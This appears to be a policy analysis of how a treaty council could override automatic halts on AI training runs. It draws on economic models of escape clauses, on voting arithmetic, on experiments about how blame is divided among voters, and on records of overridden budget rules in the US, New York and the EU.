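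If checking takes few enough resources, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may do anything below the threshold without asking. An agent who finds the threshold too restrictive can request a check, and the principal then permits the action that is efficient given the facts. For AI training, a developer could train freely below a size limit and request an inspection for a larger run. If the inspectors confirmed the developer's reason, it would be allowed a run of the size the evidence justified, which might be smaller than it wanted.

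An inspection is worthwhile only if the halt is likely enough to be a mistake. Suppose a mistaken halt does 60 units of damage and a perfectly accurate inspection uses resources worth 10 units. The inspection is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is more than one in six. Developers would request an inspection after every halt if requests were free, so the council might have to charge for them or screen out weak cases.

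In an earlier version of Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, when checks cost more, the best rule in theory may be for the principal to check only intermediate actions and let some larger ones through unchecked. This can work because an agent with a moderate need doesn't want to go that far, so the largest option tempts only agents with an extreme need. The rule would be reckless for regulating AI, because a developer might well want the largest run for reasons unrelated to need. It also requires the principal to stick to outcomes that everyone can see are inefficient. If the principal can't do that, the ordinary threshold with an escape clause is always best.

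Inspectors do not have to check every claim. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), a principal who can commit fully to a plan approves efficient agents without inspection, excludes inefficient ones and inspects those in between at random. Agents in the middle group get a reward when an inspection confirms that they told the truth. The plan relies on the principal continuing to inspect even when most claims turn out to be true, which a treaty agency with a tight budget could easily stop doing.

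These models support a reason-giving requirement only if someone can test the reason. A developer that wrongly claims a faulty test triggered a halt loses nothing by writing the claim down, unless a reviewer can examine the test and refuse the override. A written reason could still matter by making its author easier to blame, but Halac and Yared's model does not include that effect.

### Overrides that need the other side's consent

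*Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips* (Piguillem and Riboni, 2020) models a spending limit that politicians always set aside. Two parties alternate in power at random and want to spend public money on different things. The governing party may lose the next election, so it prefers to borrow and spend now. It proposes a budget above the limit. If the opposition agrees, the two parties waive the limit for that period only. If the opposition refuses, the limit applies, and the governing party chooses how to spend within it.

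A simplified version shows why such a limit can still reduce borrowing. Suppose the state collects 100 in each of two years and can borrow without interest. Each of the two parties values only its own projects and has an even chance of governing in the second year. With no limit, the party governing in the first year borrows 100 and spends all 200 on its projects that year, because money left for the second year is worth only half as much to it.

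Now suppose that a refusal by the opposition shuts the government down for the first year. The full 200 is then available in the second year, and the opposition has an even chance of controlling that money, so it can expect 100 from refusing. To borrow and spend everything now, the governing party must give the opposition 100, which leaves 100 for itself. It can expect the same 100 without borrowing, so it has no reason to borrow. Under a milder limit that only required a balanced budget, the opposition could expect just 50 from refusing, and the governing party could get its consent by giving it 50.

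In Piguillem and Riboni's full model, legislators override the rule every time and still borrow, but less than they would without a rule. A rule that is always overridden can therefore still restrain legislators, provided that they have to make concessions to override it. Lohmann's override is also valuable, although nobody uses it, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of a clause's value.

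How harsh the default should be depends on how much the parties disagree. If they want opposite things, a shutdown gives the opposition the most bargaining power. If they want similar things, the opposition would rather let the governing party have its way than suffer a shutdown, so its threat to refuse isn't credible. On the AI council, cautious states might want the medical research that a total halt would stop, and would then consent to an override in return for few concessions. A narrower halt that exempted this research could give them more bargaining power.

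The bargain might also have nothing to do with safety. In the model, the opposition wants money left over for later, so its demands help to limit debt. A cautious state on the council might instead vote to lift the halt in return for cheap chips or a trade deal, without reducing the risk. The model supports an override by consent if the concessions are smaller runs, better safeguards or shorter suspensions, but offers little support for one if states can sell their votes for anything.

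*Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* deals more directly with supermajorities. In its model, swing voters' preferences may change over time and the government has a reason to overspend. Under certain conditions, requiring a parliamentary supermajority to approve a deficit is better than a strict rule or no rule. Bargaining for the extra votes may improve the result further when the governing majority is small, but when the majority is large, it distorts spending and can make the requirement worse than no rule. The right threshold therefore depends on how large a majority the governing side already has, which a treaty's drafters cannot know in advance.

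### How many votes the council should require

A vote can also pool states' judgements about whether a halt is a mistake. Suppose each of the 15 states decides independently, favouring an override with probability 0.6 when the halt is a mistake and 0.3 when it is warranted. These invented numbers describe states that are only moderately good at telling mistaken halts from warranted ones.

If an override requires eight votes, the council lifts 79% of mistaken halts and 5% of warranted ones. Requiring ten votes, a two-thirds majority, lowers those shares to 40% and 0.4%, and requiring twelve lowers them to 9% and 0.01%. With a two-thirds requirement, the council almost never lifts a warranted halt, but it leaves most mistaken halts in force.

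If mistaken and warranted halts are equally common, raising the requirement from eight votes to ten makes sense only if wrongly lifting a halt is more than about eight times as bad as wrongly keeping one. For an increase from ten to twelve, the ratio must be about 88. Someone who thinks an unsafe model could kill millions might accept even the second ratio, while someone mainly worried about delayed medicines would reject the first.

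The calculation assumes that states vote independently, which is unlikely. They have allies, and they may also rely on the same evaluators or hear from the same companies. In the next table, each bloc votes as one, with the same probabilities as a single state had before. Each cell gives the share of mistaken halts that the council lifts, followed by the share of warranted halts that it lifts.

| Votes needed | 15 independent states | Three blocs of five | Blocs of eight and seven | All 15 together |
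|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79% / 5% | 65% / 22% | 60% / 30% | 60% / 30% |
| 10 | 40% / 0.4% | 65% / 22% | 36% / 9% | 60% / 30% |
| 12 | 9% / 0.01% | 22% / 3% | 36% / 9% | 60% / 30% |

With three equal blocs, any two have ten votes, so requiring ten offers no more protection than requiring eight. The council then lifts 22% of warranted halts, compared with 0.4% if states voted independently. If every state follows the same leader, the number of votes required makes no difference. A treaty could require votes from each bloc, but that would give every bloc a veto, and the rule would need revising whenever alliances changed.

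Renewal votes have a similar weakness. If the council can renew a 90-day suspension, and each renewal vote independently has a 90% chance of passing, the suspension will be renewed five times in a row 59% of the time. Most such suspensions would therefore last at least about 18 months, even though each was meant to last three months.

However, the same states with the same interests vote each time. If a suspension that passes once is certain to pass again, it survives five votes 90% of the time, and the later votes have no effect. Normalisation, where each renewal makes the next more likely, lies between these cases. For example, if each renewal halved the chance that the next one failed, 82% of suspensions would survive five votes, and about 81% would never end. A renewal vote is more likely to restrain the council if new evidence is required first or if different people vote.

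### The case for having no override

Without an override clause, nobody can lobby for its use and no exception can become routine. In the council examples, if mistaken and warranted halts are equally common and 15 independent states decide by simple majority, having no clause is better only if wrongly lifting a halt is more than 16 times as bad as wrongly keeping one. If the states vote in three equal blocs, that threshold falls to three times as bad, which is easy to believe for a halt meant to prevent a catastrophe.

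The theory of saving also supports a firm limit. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) concerns the choice between committing in advance not to overspend and keeping the freedom to respond to events. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions that minimum is the only restriction. The AI equivalent would be a ceiling on training runs that no vote could lift, with freedom to choose below it. The result does not mean that every halt should be absolute, since the saver keeps discretion over everything above the minimum.

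Halac and Yared (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, studied governments that obey a deficit limit only because of penalties. Under a condition on how likely shocks of different sizes are, the best rule is a limit with the largest available penalty for any breach. Letting governments break the limit in extreme cases is best only if the penalties are weak and such cases are rare. Otherwise, the limit should be one that governments will respect even in a crisis. An AI treaty with no override would likewise need a trigger high or accurate enough that states would comply every time it fired.

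The case fails if the trigger is often wrong, because nobody can lift a mistaken halt quickly. Orphanides (1999) found that when discretion offers useful flexibility, a strict monetary rule remains optimal only under certain circumstances. Piguillem and Riboni compared a balanced-budget rule that the parties could waive by consent with one that they could not. The strict rule stopped debt from growing, but it also removed the governing party's reason to share spending with the opposition and lowered overall welfare. They proved this only for particular parameter values and used simulations for the rest.

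An escape clause also fails if states can easily get out by another route. Halac and Yared (2014) contrast countries whose fiscal rules have formal escape clauses with France and Germany, which abandoned their fiscal rules less formally in 2003. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a treaty without an escape clause works like one with an impossibly high penalty, and it eventually breaks down unless governments care a great deal about the future. In Piguillem and Riboni's model, a governing party can break the rule alone, but doing so ends all future compromise. In one of their simulations with sharply opposed parties, a short-sighted party broke the rule and a patient one did not.

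Having no override is therefore easiest to defend for the few halts where the trigger is reliable, wrongly lifting the halt could be catastrophic, and repealing the rule or withdrawing from it is harder than complying. For a threshold based on computing power, which becomes outdated as algorithms improve, an override clause is more useful if it places a real burden on whoever invokes it and requires an independent check.

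### Blame as a missing cost

None of the four models includes blame that can fall on one person and not another. In Lohmann's model, the government faces the same penalty for an override whether it turns out well or badly. In Rosendorff and Milner's, governments respond to firms and consumers, but nobody holds them responsible for harm after they use the escape clause. Halac and Yared's model has a principal who never has to defend a decision to an angry public, and the parties in Piguillem and Riboni's care about what the state spends, not about who approved the waiver.

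A model could include blame among the downsides of an override, but the amount of blame each voter expects would then depend on the voting rule. Suppose that lifting a halt would bring 80 units of blame in total and that everyone who supports it gains 20. An official deciding alone would leave the halt in place. If ten states had to agree and the public divided the blame evenly among them, each would carry only 8, and all ten would vote to lift it. A supermajority rule requires more votes, but it could also make each voter more willing to support an override. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people divide blame among those who share a decision.

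## Experiments on who gets blamed when a decision is delegated, shared or overridden

The example of ten states dividing 80 units of blame equally assumes that the public blames every supporter of a decision alike. To study how people divide blame, economists have used games in which a few players choose how to split some money. The players who lose from an unfair split can then deduct money from those who chose it, and the economists treat the deductions as a measure of blame.

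### Handing the decision to someone else

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, made up of a decider, a possible delegate and two recipients. The decider could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split of nine points each for the decider and the delegate and one each for the recipients. In some versions, the decider could instead pass the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. One randomly selected recipient could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth about $2.40. The seven versions had 920 participants in total, and nobody took part in more than one.

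Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment by recipients. If they delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, they lost 1.31 points and the delegate lost 3.96. Delegating reduced the decider's punishment by about 69%. Deciders seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when recipients could not.

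When other participants played the game ten times in changing groups, recipients kept sparing the deciders who delegated, even as they gained experience. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

In another version, the decider could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a known 40% chance of picking the unfair split. Deciders lost 4.64 points when they chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98, about 36% fewer, when the die picked it. This result partly supports Weaver's view that automatic rules protect politicians from blame. It also suggests that a mechanical trigger would protect ministers less than an agency with discretion would. That is an inference, and a trigger might protect them better than a die would because it responds to evidence about the model.

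Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a formula that assigns each person responsibility according to how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In their main experiment, the unfair split had a 39% chance before anyone acted, judging by participants' choices. Delegating raised this to 40%, and a delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100%. By this measure, a decider who delegates bears about 2% of the responsibility, but recipients gave the decider about a quarter of the two players' total punishment. Even so, the formula explained differences in punishment across the experiments better than the unfairness of the outcome or the players' apparent intentions did.

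*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that deciders who delegated received less punishment than those who chose directly, even when the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. This contradicts the formula, which implies that passing a decision to someone whose choice is certain in advance shifts no blame. Recipients punished a delegate who chose between the unfair splits, but not one who could only start a random draw. By inference, a council could shift some blame for an override to a technical panel that decides how to lift the halt but cannot keep it in place.

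### Sharing the decision in a vote

Voting shares a decision among several people without delegating it. In Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, 144 students played in groups of three voters and three recipients. The voters chose publicly, one after another, between an equal split and an unequal split that gave each voter nine points and each recipient one point, and two votes decided the outcome. The recipients stated in advance how they would punish each voter in every possible sequence of votes.

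They took the most from the pivotal voter, whose vote completed the majority. Voters who supported the unfair split after it had already won lost 0.86 points on average, and those who voted against it lost 0.15.

Some voters tried to avoid casting the deciding vote. Of the 72 voters, 43 always chose the unfair split when they voted last and their vote decided the result. But nine of these 43 chose the equal split when they voted second and the first voter had chosen the unfair one, which left the decision to the third voter. This choice also had a higher average payoff (7.75 points) than completing a majority for the unfair split (7.10 points).

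Later experiments disagree about how much the pivotal vote matters. *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026) reports a modified version of the original experiment, run over six rounds with 270 participants in Hamburg. Recipients took the most points from the first person to vote for the unfair split. *Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five voters and five recipients in Konstanz. In the version where recipients could only punish, they took the most points from the pivotal voter, as in the original experiment. The table gives the average points each voter lost when the unfair split won.

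| Voter's role in the unfair result | Bartling and colleagues | Kraus | Bhatia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to vote for it | 1.72 | 2.30 | 1.18 |
| Second of the three votes needed | No such role | No such role | 0.99 |
| Completed the majority | 2.12 | 1.82 | 1.52 |

The evidence that the pivotal voter receives extra blame is stronger than the evidence that the first voter does. When Kraus analysed all the possible motives for punishment together, the effect of completing the majority persisted, while the effect of voting first weakened. Bhatia and colleagues found no significant difference between the first supporter and the second. Their best single predictor of punishment was whether someone had voted for the unfair split. Recipients also differed. Some hardly punished anyone, some mainly punished the pivotal voter, and others punished according to how people voted.

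The two experiments may disagree because unfair results were rarer in Kraus's, occurring in 20% of group decisions compared with 67% in the earlier experiment. Kraus suggests that this rarity may have affected what participants thought deserved punishment. If so, the first state to support an override would be most exposed to blame while overrides are rare, and less exposed as they become routine. This is speculative, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

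Adding supporters reduced the punishment each one received. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, recipients took about four points in total from the supporters of the unfair split, whether there were two supporters or three. Each supporter lost about 2.0 points when there were two and 1.4 when there were three. This roughly matches the assumption in the example of the ten states, but the rules of the game may have helped to produce it. Recipients could take away only seven points in total, so they could not take seven from every supporter even if they wanted to.

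Bhatia and colleagues also tested whether people give credit as readily as blame. When recipients could both reward and punish, they gave 2.84 punishment points after an unfair result but 0.91 reward points after a fair one. That was hardly more than the 0.83 reward points they gave after an unfair result. This is consistent with Weaver's claim that politicians have more to fear from blame than to gain from credit.

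### The member who makes the proposal

Someone has to propose an override before a council can vote on it. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson studied group decisions that begin with a proposal, using 96 participants and 20 rounds per session. In each round, five people with unequal voting weights decided how much of a sum to keep and how much to leave for the other participants. The computer picked one of the five to make a proposal, which needed a majority of the weighted votes to pass. Recipients did not learn how individuals had voted, and each recipient could distribute 30 penalty points at no cost.

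Recipients concentrated their punishment more on the proposer when the proposal was more selfish. In about 80% of unfair cases, they ignored the members' voting weights. They also gave extra punishment to the member with the largest weight. But when that member had 53% of the votes, and so could have blocked any proposal, recipients did not punish the member further for failing to block it.

In a second experiment, with 24 participants, the proposer of an unfair split received about 15 of the 30 penalty points, and each of the other members received about two. When the group voted the proposal down, the proposer still received about 15 points if the rejection led to a fair split and 13 if it left everyone with nothing.

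A third experiment, an online survey of 1,004 people in the United Kingdom, tested whether the proposer was just a convenient target for anger. Respondents guessed how a group had divided a donation between two charities, and could earn more for accurate guesses. Their guesses were closer to the division the proposer preferred than to the divisions other members preferred. People therefore seem to believe that proposers really have more influence.

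This changes the example of the ten states. In the second experiment, the proposer received roughly 60% of the points that recipients used. If the same share of the 80 units fell on the state that proposes an override, it would carry 48 units, far more than the 20 it gains. The other nine would carry fewer than four each. Each state would therefore be willing to vote for an override that another state proposed, but would not want to propose one itself.

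The council could avoid this deadlock if an official made the proposal. Under the MIRI draft treaty, only the director-general can propose a higher size limit, so the director-general would probably get much more of the blame than the states that voted for the change. This is an inference from games about money, but it gives states a reason to prefer changing the limit over proposing an exemption themselves.

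Other evidence suggests that who proposes a decision matters less for blame when the members differ in status. *Attribution of responsibility for corrupt decisions* (Montero, Possajennikov and Verbel, 2024) reports a bribery experiment in which either a citizen or a public official could offer the other a corrupt deal. Blame depended more on who was the official than on who had proposed the deal and who had accepted it. Kraus also cites a committee experiment in which participants did not punish others merely for controlling the agenda. On an AI council, the public might therefore blame the United States or China for an override that a small state had proposed.

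A secret ballot would probably not remove the blame. Duch and colleagues hid the proposer's identity and the voting weights from some recipients, who still used an average of 26.7 penalty points after very selfish decisions. Recipients with full information used 29.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those without the information spread their points at random, which suggests that after a secret vote on an override, states that opposed it could be blamed too. The test was not very sensitive, because punishing was free and most recipients were already close to the maximum of 30 points.

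### Acting against a default

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. Kraus reports that earlier research repeatedly found this bias in judgements of individuals, and that researchers commonly explain it by saying that an act reveals a person's intentions more clearly than a failure to act does. Duch and colleagues think the bias may be why recipients targeted the proposer and overlooked the member who could have blocked the proposal.

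Kraus tested whether the bias also applies to group decisions. The computer preselected one of the two splits for every voter and recorded it as the voter's choice if the voter did nothing for 30 seconds. If the bias does apply, people should blame a voter less for an unfair vote when the unfair split is the default, because the voter has not overridden anything.

The results were mixed. Completing the majority added 0.51 points to a voter's punishment when the unfair split was the default and 0.95 when the equal split was. Being the first to vote unfairly added slightly more under the unfair default (1.38 points) than under the equal one (1.17), but this difference was not significant. Once Kraus accounted for how each person had voted and in what position, the default no longer had a clear effect on punishment.

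Recipients in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment blamed people to some extent for missing a chance to prevent an unfair split. A decider who delegated lost 1.31 points when the delegate chose the unfair split, compared with 0.75 points for a delegate who had no say when the decider chose it. The difference may be because the decider could have guaranteed an equal split. But the delegate who made the unfair choice lost about three times as much as the decider who delegated, so making the choice still mattered most.

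For an AI council, lifting a halt is an act, and leaving it in force is an omission. If omission bias carries over, the public would blame members more for an accident after an override than for equal harm from a halt, such as deaths from a delayed medicine. Members would then keep some halts they privately believed to be mistakes. An override that stands until revoked would reverse this incentive once it had passed, because continued training would become the default and failing to stop it would be only an omission.

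It may make little difference whether a halt comes from a machine's test result or from a colleague. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), Kirchkamp and Strobel had people make a joint decision with either another person or a machine. The type of partner had no effect on perceived responsibility or guilt, and only a small and insignificant effect on what people chose. Sharing a decision with a machine differs from overruling one, so the result is only indirect evidence about officials who override an automatic halt.

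### Who would be exposed under each design

None of these experiments included an override clause, so predictions about the four designs are inferences. In the Zurich experiments, a player could lose at most seven points, about $17. Players there also acted for themselves, while council delegates answer to governments. Several experiments repeated the game, but in changing groups, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate over many rounds. The harm was also certain, immediate and profitable for those who chose it. After an AI override, the harm might never come, or might come years later from a decision members made in good faith.

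Under a supermajority override, the states most exposed to blame would probably be the one that proposes it and, in a public roll call, the one that casts the tenth vote. A state that wants the halt lifted may therefore vote against the override early on and hope that enough others vote in favour. If several states do this, the override could fail even though ten of them want it. A simultaneous vote would hide who came tenth. States could also look for an eleventh supporter, so that no single vote is necessary. Both arrangements would make individual states less exposed and overrides therefore more likely.

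A time-limited suspension would expose its supporters to blame for any accident it leads to, just as an open-ended override would. But under the suspension, the halt would return on day 91 without a vote. Companies that lost money from its return would have no recent act to blame, though they could still complain that the council had set too short a period. Members might therefore find it easier to support a suspension than an override they would later have to vote to end. The expiry date is unlikely to protect them completely, though, since deciders who left an unfair choice to a die still lost almost three points.

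With a recurring renewal vote, a state must propose each extension and risk blame for it. That risk may shrink as renewals become routine. If the public already thinks a renewal is 90% certain, then under Bartling and Fischbacher's formula, the states that pass it are responsible only for the last ten percentage points, and most of the blame for a later accident belongs to earlier decisions. Each renewal would then carry less risk of blame for its supporters than the one before, which could drive normalisation. Allowing renewal unless a state objects would probably reduce the risk further, because supporters would only be following a default.

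A signed statement of reasons would publicly attach a name to the override. Members might want a spokesperson or a technical official to sign it, but this could backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott compared unfair decisions announced by the decision maker with those announced by a spokesperson. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. They traced the increase to the way spokespersons delivered the message. This suggests that an official who signed for the council would attract blame without sparing the states that voted for the override. If the treaty required all ten supporting states to sign, they could not choose a junior official to take the blame, but each might feel less exposed than a single signatory would.

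## Records of supermajority overrides and reversed votes

For decades, legislatures, town boards and international councils have set aside automatic rules under various voting rules. Unlike the students in the blame experiments, the people who voted usually had to answer for the result. Most of the automatic rules concern public money, and a later government can repay a debt, so the records are more useful for comparing voting rules than for predicting how often a council would lift an AI halt.

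### Spending cuts that an ordinary law could change

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors, set yearly limits on the US federal deficit, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than $10 billion, the government had to make automatic across-the-board spending cuts, called a sequester, with half falling on defence. Social Security and many other programmes were exempt.

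The Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, had the final say on the size of the cuts. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that such an official may not carry out the laws. Congress responded in 1987 by giving the job to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president. The same law raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. In 1990, when the deficit was heading far above the next target, Congress replaced the targets with limits on spending.

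The Budget Control Act of 2011 used automatic cuts as a threat. It capped annual spending for ten years and asked a committee of 12 members of Congress to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings. If it failed, cuts that both parties disliked would begin in January 2013. The committee reached no agreement, and the cuts took effect in March 2013 after Congress delayed them by two months. Laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 overrode the original caps by raising them for all eight years from 2014 to 2021.

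Congress originally meant the 2011 mechanism's cuts to Medicare and some other benefit programmes to end in 2021. According to OMB (2025), a series of later laws extended them, and the one passed in 2019 carried them to 2029. Budget estimates count future cuts as savings, so an extension can offset new spending in those estimates. One of the extensions came in a law that restored military pensions. Congress kept these cuts because they helped it to spend, but relaxed other automatic cuts that limited its spending.

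### The pay-as-you-go cuts that never happened

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO) is meant to stop new tax and benefit laws from adding to the deficit. The Office of Management and Budget records each law's estimated effect on two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten, and spreads the effect evenly over each period. A law that adds $10 billion to deficits over five years puts $2 billion on the five-year scorecard for each year. If either scorecard shows a net deficit increase for the coming year when the congressional session ends, the president must order spending cuts within 14 days.

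No president has ever ordered the automatic spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 whose effects Congress wholly or partly kept off the scorecards. Five other provisions erased the accumulated balances, including one in 2018 that erased a net saving. On the ten-year scorecard, Congress excluded or erased about $17 trillion in total.

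The override rate for PAYGO is undefined because Congress always acted before any automatic cuts could take effect. A count of cancelled cuts would be zero, the same as for a rule that everyone obeyed.

The act lets Congress keep spending off the scorecards by designating it an emergency, which requires claiming that there is one. But of the $10.2 trillion that Congress excluded on the ten-year measure, only about 20% carried this label, mostly from the pandemic year 2020. About 77% came from clauses that told OMB not to count a law. OMB (2026) reports no emergency designations in 2025. Lawmakers had little need to claim an emergency, since a clause that gave no reason had the same effect.

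Congress has also delayed the cuts before cancelling them. The Honoring our PACT Act of 2022, a law on veterans' health care, added $340 billion to the scorecard. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* shows that a later bill postponed the balance and that Congress eventually wiped it. OMB (2025) attributes the zero balance at the end of 2024 to the American Relief Act, a stopgap funding law that erased $2.4 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

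The largest cancellation followed the tax law of July 2025. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* puts the first-year debit at $529 billion. The cuts would have totalled at most $200 billion, because the PAYGO act exempts many programmes and limits the cut to Medicare to 4%. In November 2025 Congress set both balances to zero in a government funding law.

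### Sixty votes in the Senate and a majority in the House

Members of Congress can object to a bill that breaks certain budget limits by raising a point of order. In the Senate, waiving most of these objections takes three fifths of all senators, which is 60 votes when no seat is vacant. The House usually waives them in advance through the resolution that sets the terms of debate for a bill, which needs only a simple majority. A united House majority can therefore set the limits aside on its own, while a Senate majority with fewer than 60 seats needs votes from the other party.

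A count of waiver votes would not give a reliable override rate for either chamber. A single House resolution can waive every objection to a bill without listing them. In the Senate, a bill that breaks a limit needs no waiver if nobody objects, so the count would miss that override. Sponsors may also drop a provision they expect to lose, and the count would then miss a case where the rule worked.

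The 2025 tax law shows how the 60-vote rule can make an automatic spending cut harder to cancel. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and passed the law under reconciliation, a procedure that allows some budget bills to pass by simple majority. But a senator can object to provisions extraneous to the budget, and keeping them takes 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that a clause exempting a bill from PAYGO could count as extraneous. Republicans could therefore cut taxes on their own but needed Democratic votes to cancel the spending cuts that would follow.

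They got those votes on the November funding law, which ended a government shutdown and passed the Senate 60 to 40. Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* that the PAYGO clause had nothing to do with funding the government and was included only because the bill needed 60 votes anyway.

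In Piguillem and Riboni's model, an opposition whose consent is necessary uses it to demand less borrowing. Here the Democrats were in a weak position, because refusing consent would have prolonged the shutdown and let the cuts fall on Medicare, a programme they defend, hurting their own voters. They could still use the threatened cuts to criticise the tax law and blame Republicans, and in August 2025 senior Democrats had obtained an estimate of the cuts from CBO (2025), the budget office of Congress.

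Republicans avoided another 60-vote requirement by changing how they measured the bill's cost. A reconciliation bill may not add to deficits beyond the period it covers, usually ten years. Much of the tax law extended expiring tax cuts. Senate Republicans measured its cost against a forecast that assumed those cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The Senate backed this method 53 to 47. On an AI council, a majority that lacked the ten votes for an override could likewise try to change how evaluators calculate the size of a training run.

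### New York's property tax cap

Since 2012, an automatic cap in New York State has generally limited yearly growth in the total property tax of each local government or school district to 2% or the rate of inflation, whichever is lower. According to the New York State Comptroller, a local board can override the cap by a 60% vote, while a school district needs the approval of 60% of its voters.

Counties have exceeded the tax cap far more often than school districts. In *DiNapoli: Fewer Counties Exceeding Tax Cap*, the New York State Comptroller (2015) counted 15 of the 57 counties outside New York City over the cap in 2012 (26%), 14 in 2013, 13 in 2014 and 6 in 2015 (11%). The Comptroller's *DiNapoli: Fewer School Districts Overriding Tax Cap* (2015) reports that 6.5% of school districts exceeded the cap in 2012–13, 4.7% in 2013–14 and 2.8% in 2014–15.

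More recent figures mostly count planned overrides, because local governments must tell the Comptroller in advance if they intend to override. The table gives the share that reported such plans. The figures are from the Comptroller's data, as reported by Westfair Online for 2012 and 2013, and by The Post-Journal's *Comptroller: tax cap overrides increasing* (2026) and Magrath's *State Report Shows Surge In Planned Tax Cap Overrides* (2026) for later years. A dash means these reports give no figure.

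| Type of government | Who must approve | 2012 | 2013 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | 60% of the board | 21% | 32% | 3.5% | Over 20% | 24.6% |
| Cities | 60% of the board | 20% | 30% | 13.1% | 49.2% | 45% |
| Towns | 60% of the board | 21% | 29% | 16.6% | – | 28.6% |
| Villages | 60% of the board | – | – | 22.7% | – | 35.5% |
| Fire districts | 60% of the board | 15% | 15% | 18.6% | 34.9% | 31.5% |
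| School districts | 60% of voters | 6% | 5% | – | – | 4.9% |

Plans sometimes overstate actual use. Chenango County's supervisors prepared to override the 2026 cap and held a public hearing, but Magrath reports that the county never needed the override. WXXI News' *Rising costs and state mandates pushing many NY localities* (2026) reports that about 14 counties statewide planned to exceed the cap that year and 12 did. WXXI News calls this the highest number since the cap began, but the Comptroller's earlier count was higher in each of the first three years.

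The wider electorate may not explain the whole gap between boards and school districts, because several other things differ too. A school district that loses its vote can try once more, and if it loses again it must freeze its tax at the previous year's level. A budget within the cap needs only half the votes, so a school board that asks for more takes a real risk. Towns and counties face nothing similar. Newsday found that a municipality risks little by overriding apart from anger among taxpayers, although the state has at times given tax credits to homeowners whose municipality stayed within the cap.

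The 60% requirement also adds little or nothing to a simple majority on small boards. On a five-member board, a common size for New York towns and villages, 60% is three members, which is a simple majority. On a seven-member board, it is five, one more than a majority. A drafter who copied the fraction for a small AI council could end up requiring only a simple majority.

Property taxes supplied 55% of school districts' revenue and 24% of counties'. Counties under financial stress were nearly twice as likely as other counties to exceed the cap, but high-need school districts were only about half as likely as other districts. The Comptroller explains that high-need districts receive more state aid and so depend less on property taxes. Malatras, Simons and Cummings, in *As Albany Debates a Permanent Property Tax Cap*, report that state aid for education grew by 5.2% after the cap took effect,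 which would have reduced the pressure to override. Malatras helped design the cap.

The New York figures offer little support for the idea that each override makes the next one easier. School districts attempted 48 overrides in 2012 (Education Week, 2012) and 18 in 2015 (Empire Center, *The cap buster count 2015 edition*, 2015). Attempts rose to 36 in 2016, when low inflation pushed the cap almost to zero (Associated Press, 2016). They fell to 13 the next year (Associated Press, 2017) and had reached 40 by 2026. Few local governments planned overrides in 2022, when federal pandemic aid and strong sales taxes supported their budgets, but more did once the aid ran out and inflation stayed above 2%. Overrides seem to be more common when the limit fits current costs badly.

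Some individual governments override the cap routinely. Delaware County exceeded it in each of the first four years, and five other counties did so in three of the four. A statewide override rate of 11% or 26% can therefore include both governments that treat the cap as binding and governments that it barely constrains. An AI council could similarly have a low overall override rate while granting one developer an override every time.

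### Measures that stand unless a vote stops them

Under a reversed vote, a measure takes effect automatically unless enough members vote against it. A high threshold then makes the measure harder to stop, because its opponents have to gather the votes.

The European Union adopted reversed voting after its ordinary procedure failed to discipline large countries. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended further steps against France and Germany for running excessive deficits. The recommendation failed to get the qualified majority of governments (a weighted supermajority) that it needed. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro governments rejects it within ten days. Since 2014 such a majority has required at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of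 the population. With 19 countries in the euro in 2016, a government facing a fine needed at least ten of the other 18 to vote against the fine.

The first major test came in July 2016, when the EU governments accepted the Commission's finding that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. This finding triggered a fine of up to 0.2% of national income, roughly €2 billion for Spain. The rules let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine if the country asked and gave reasons, and both countries did. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the governments let this stand in August.

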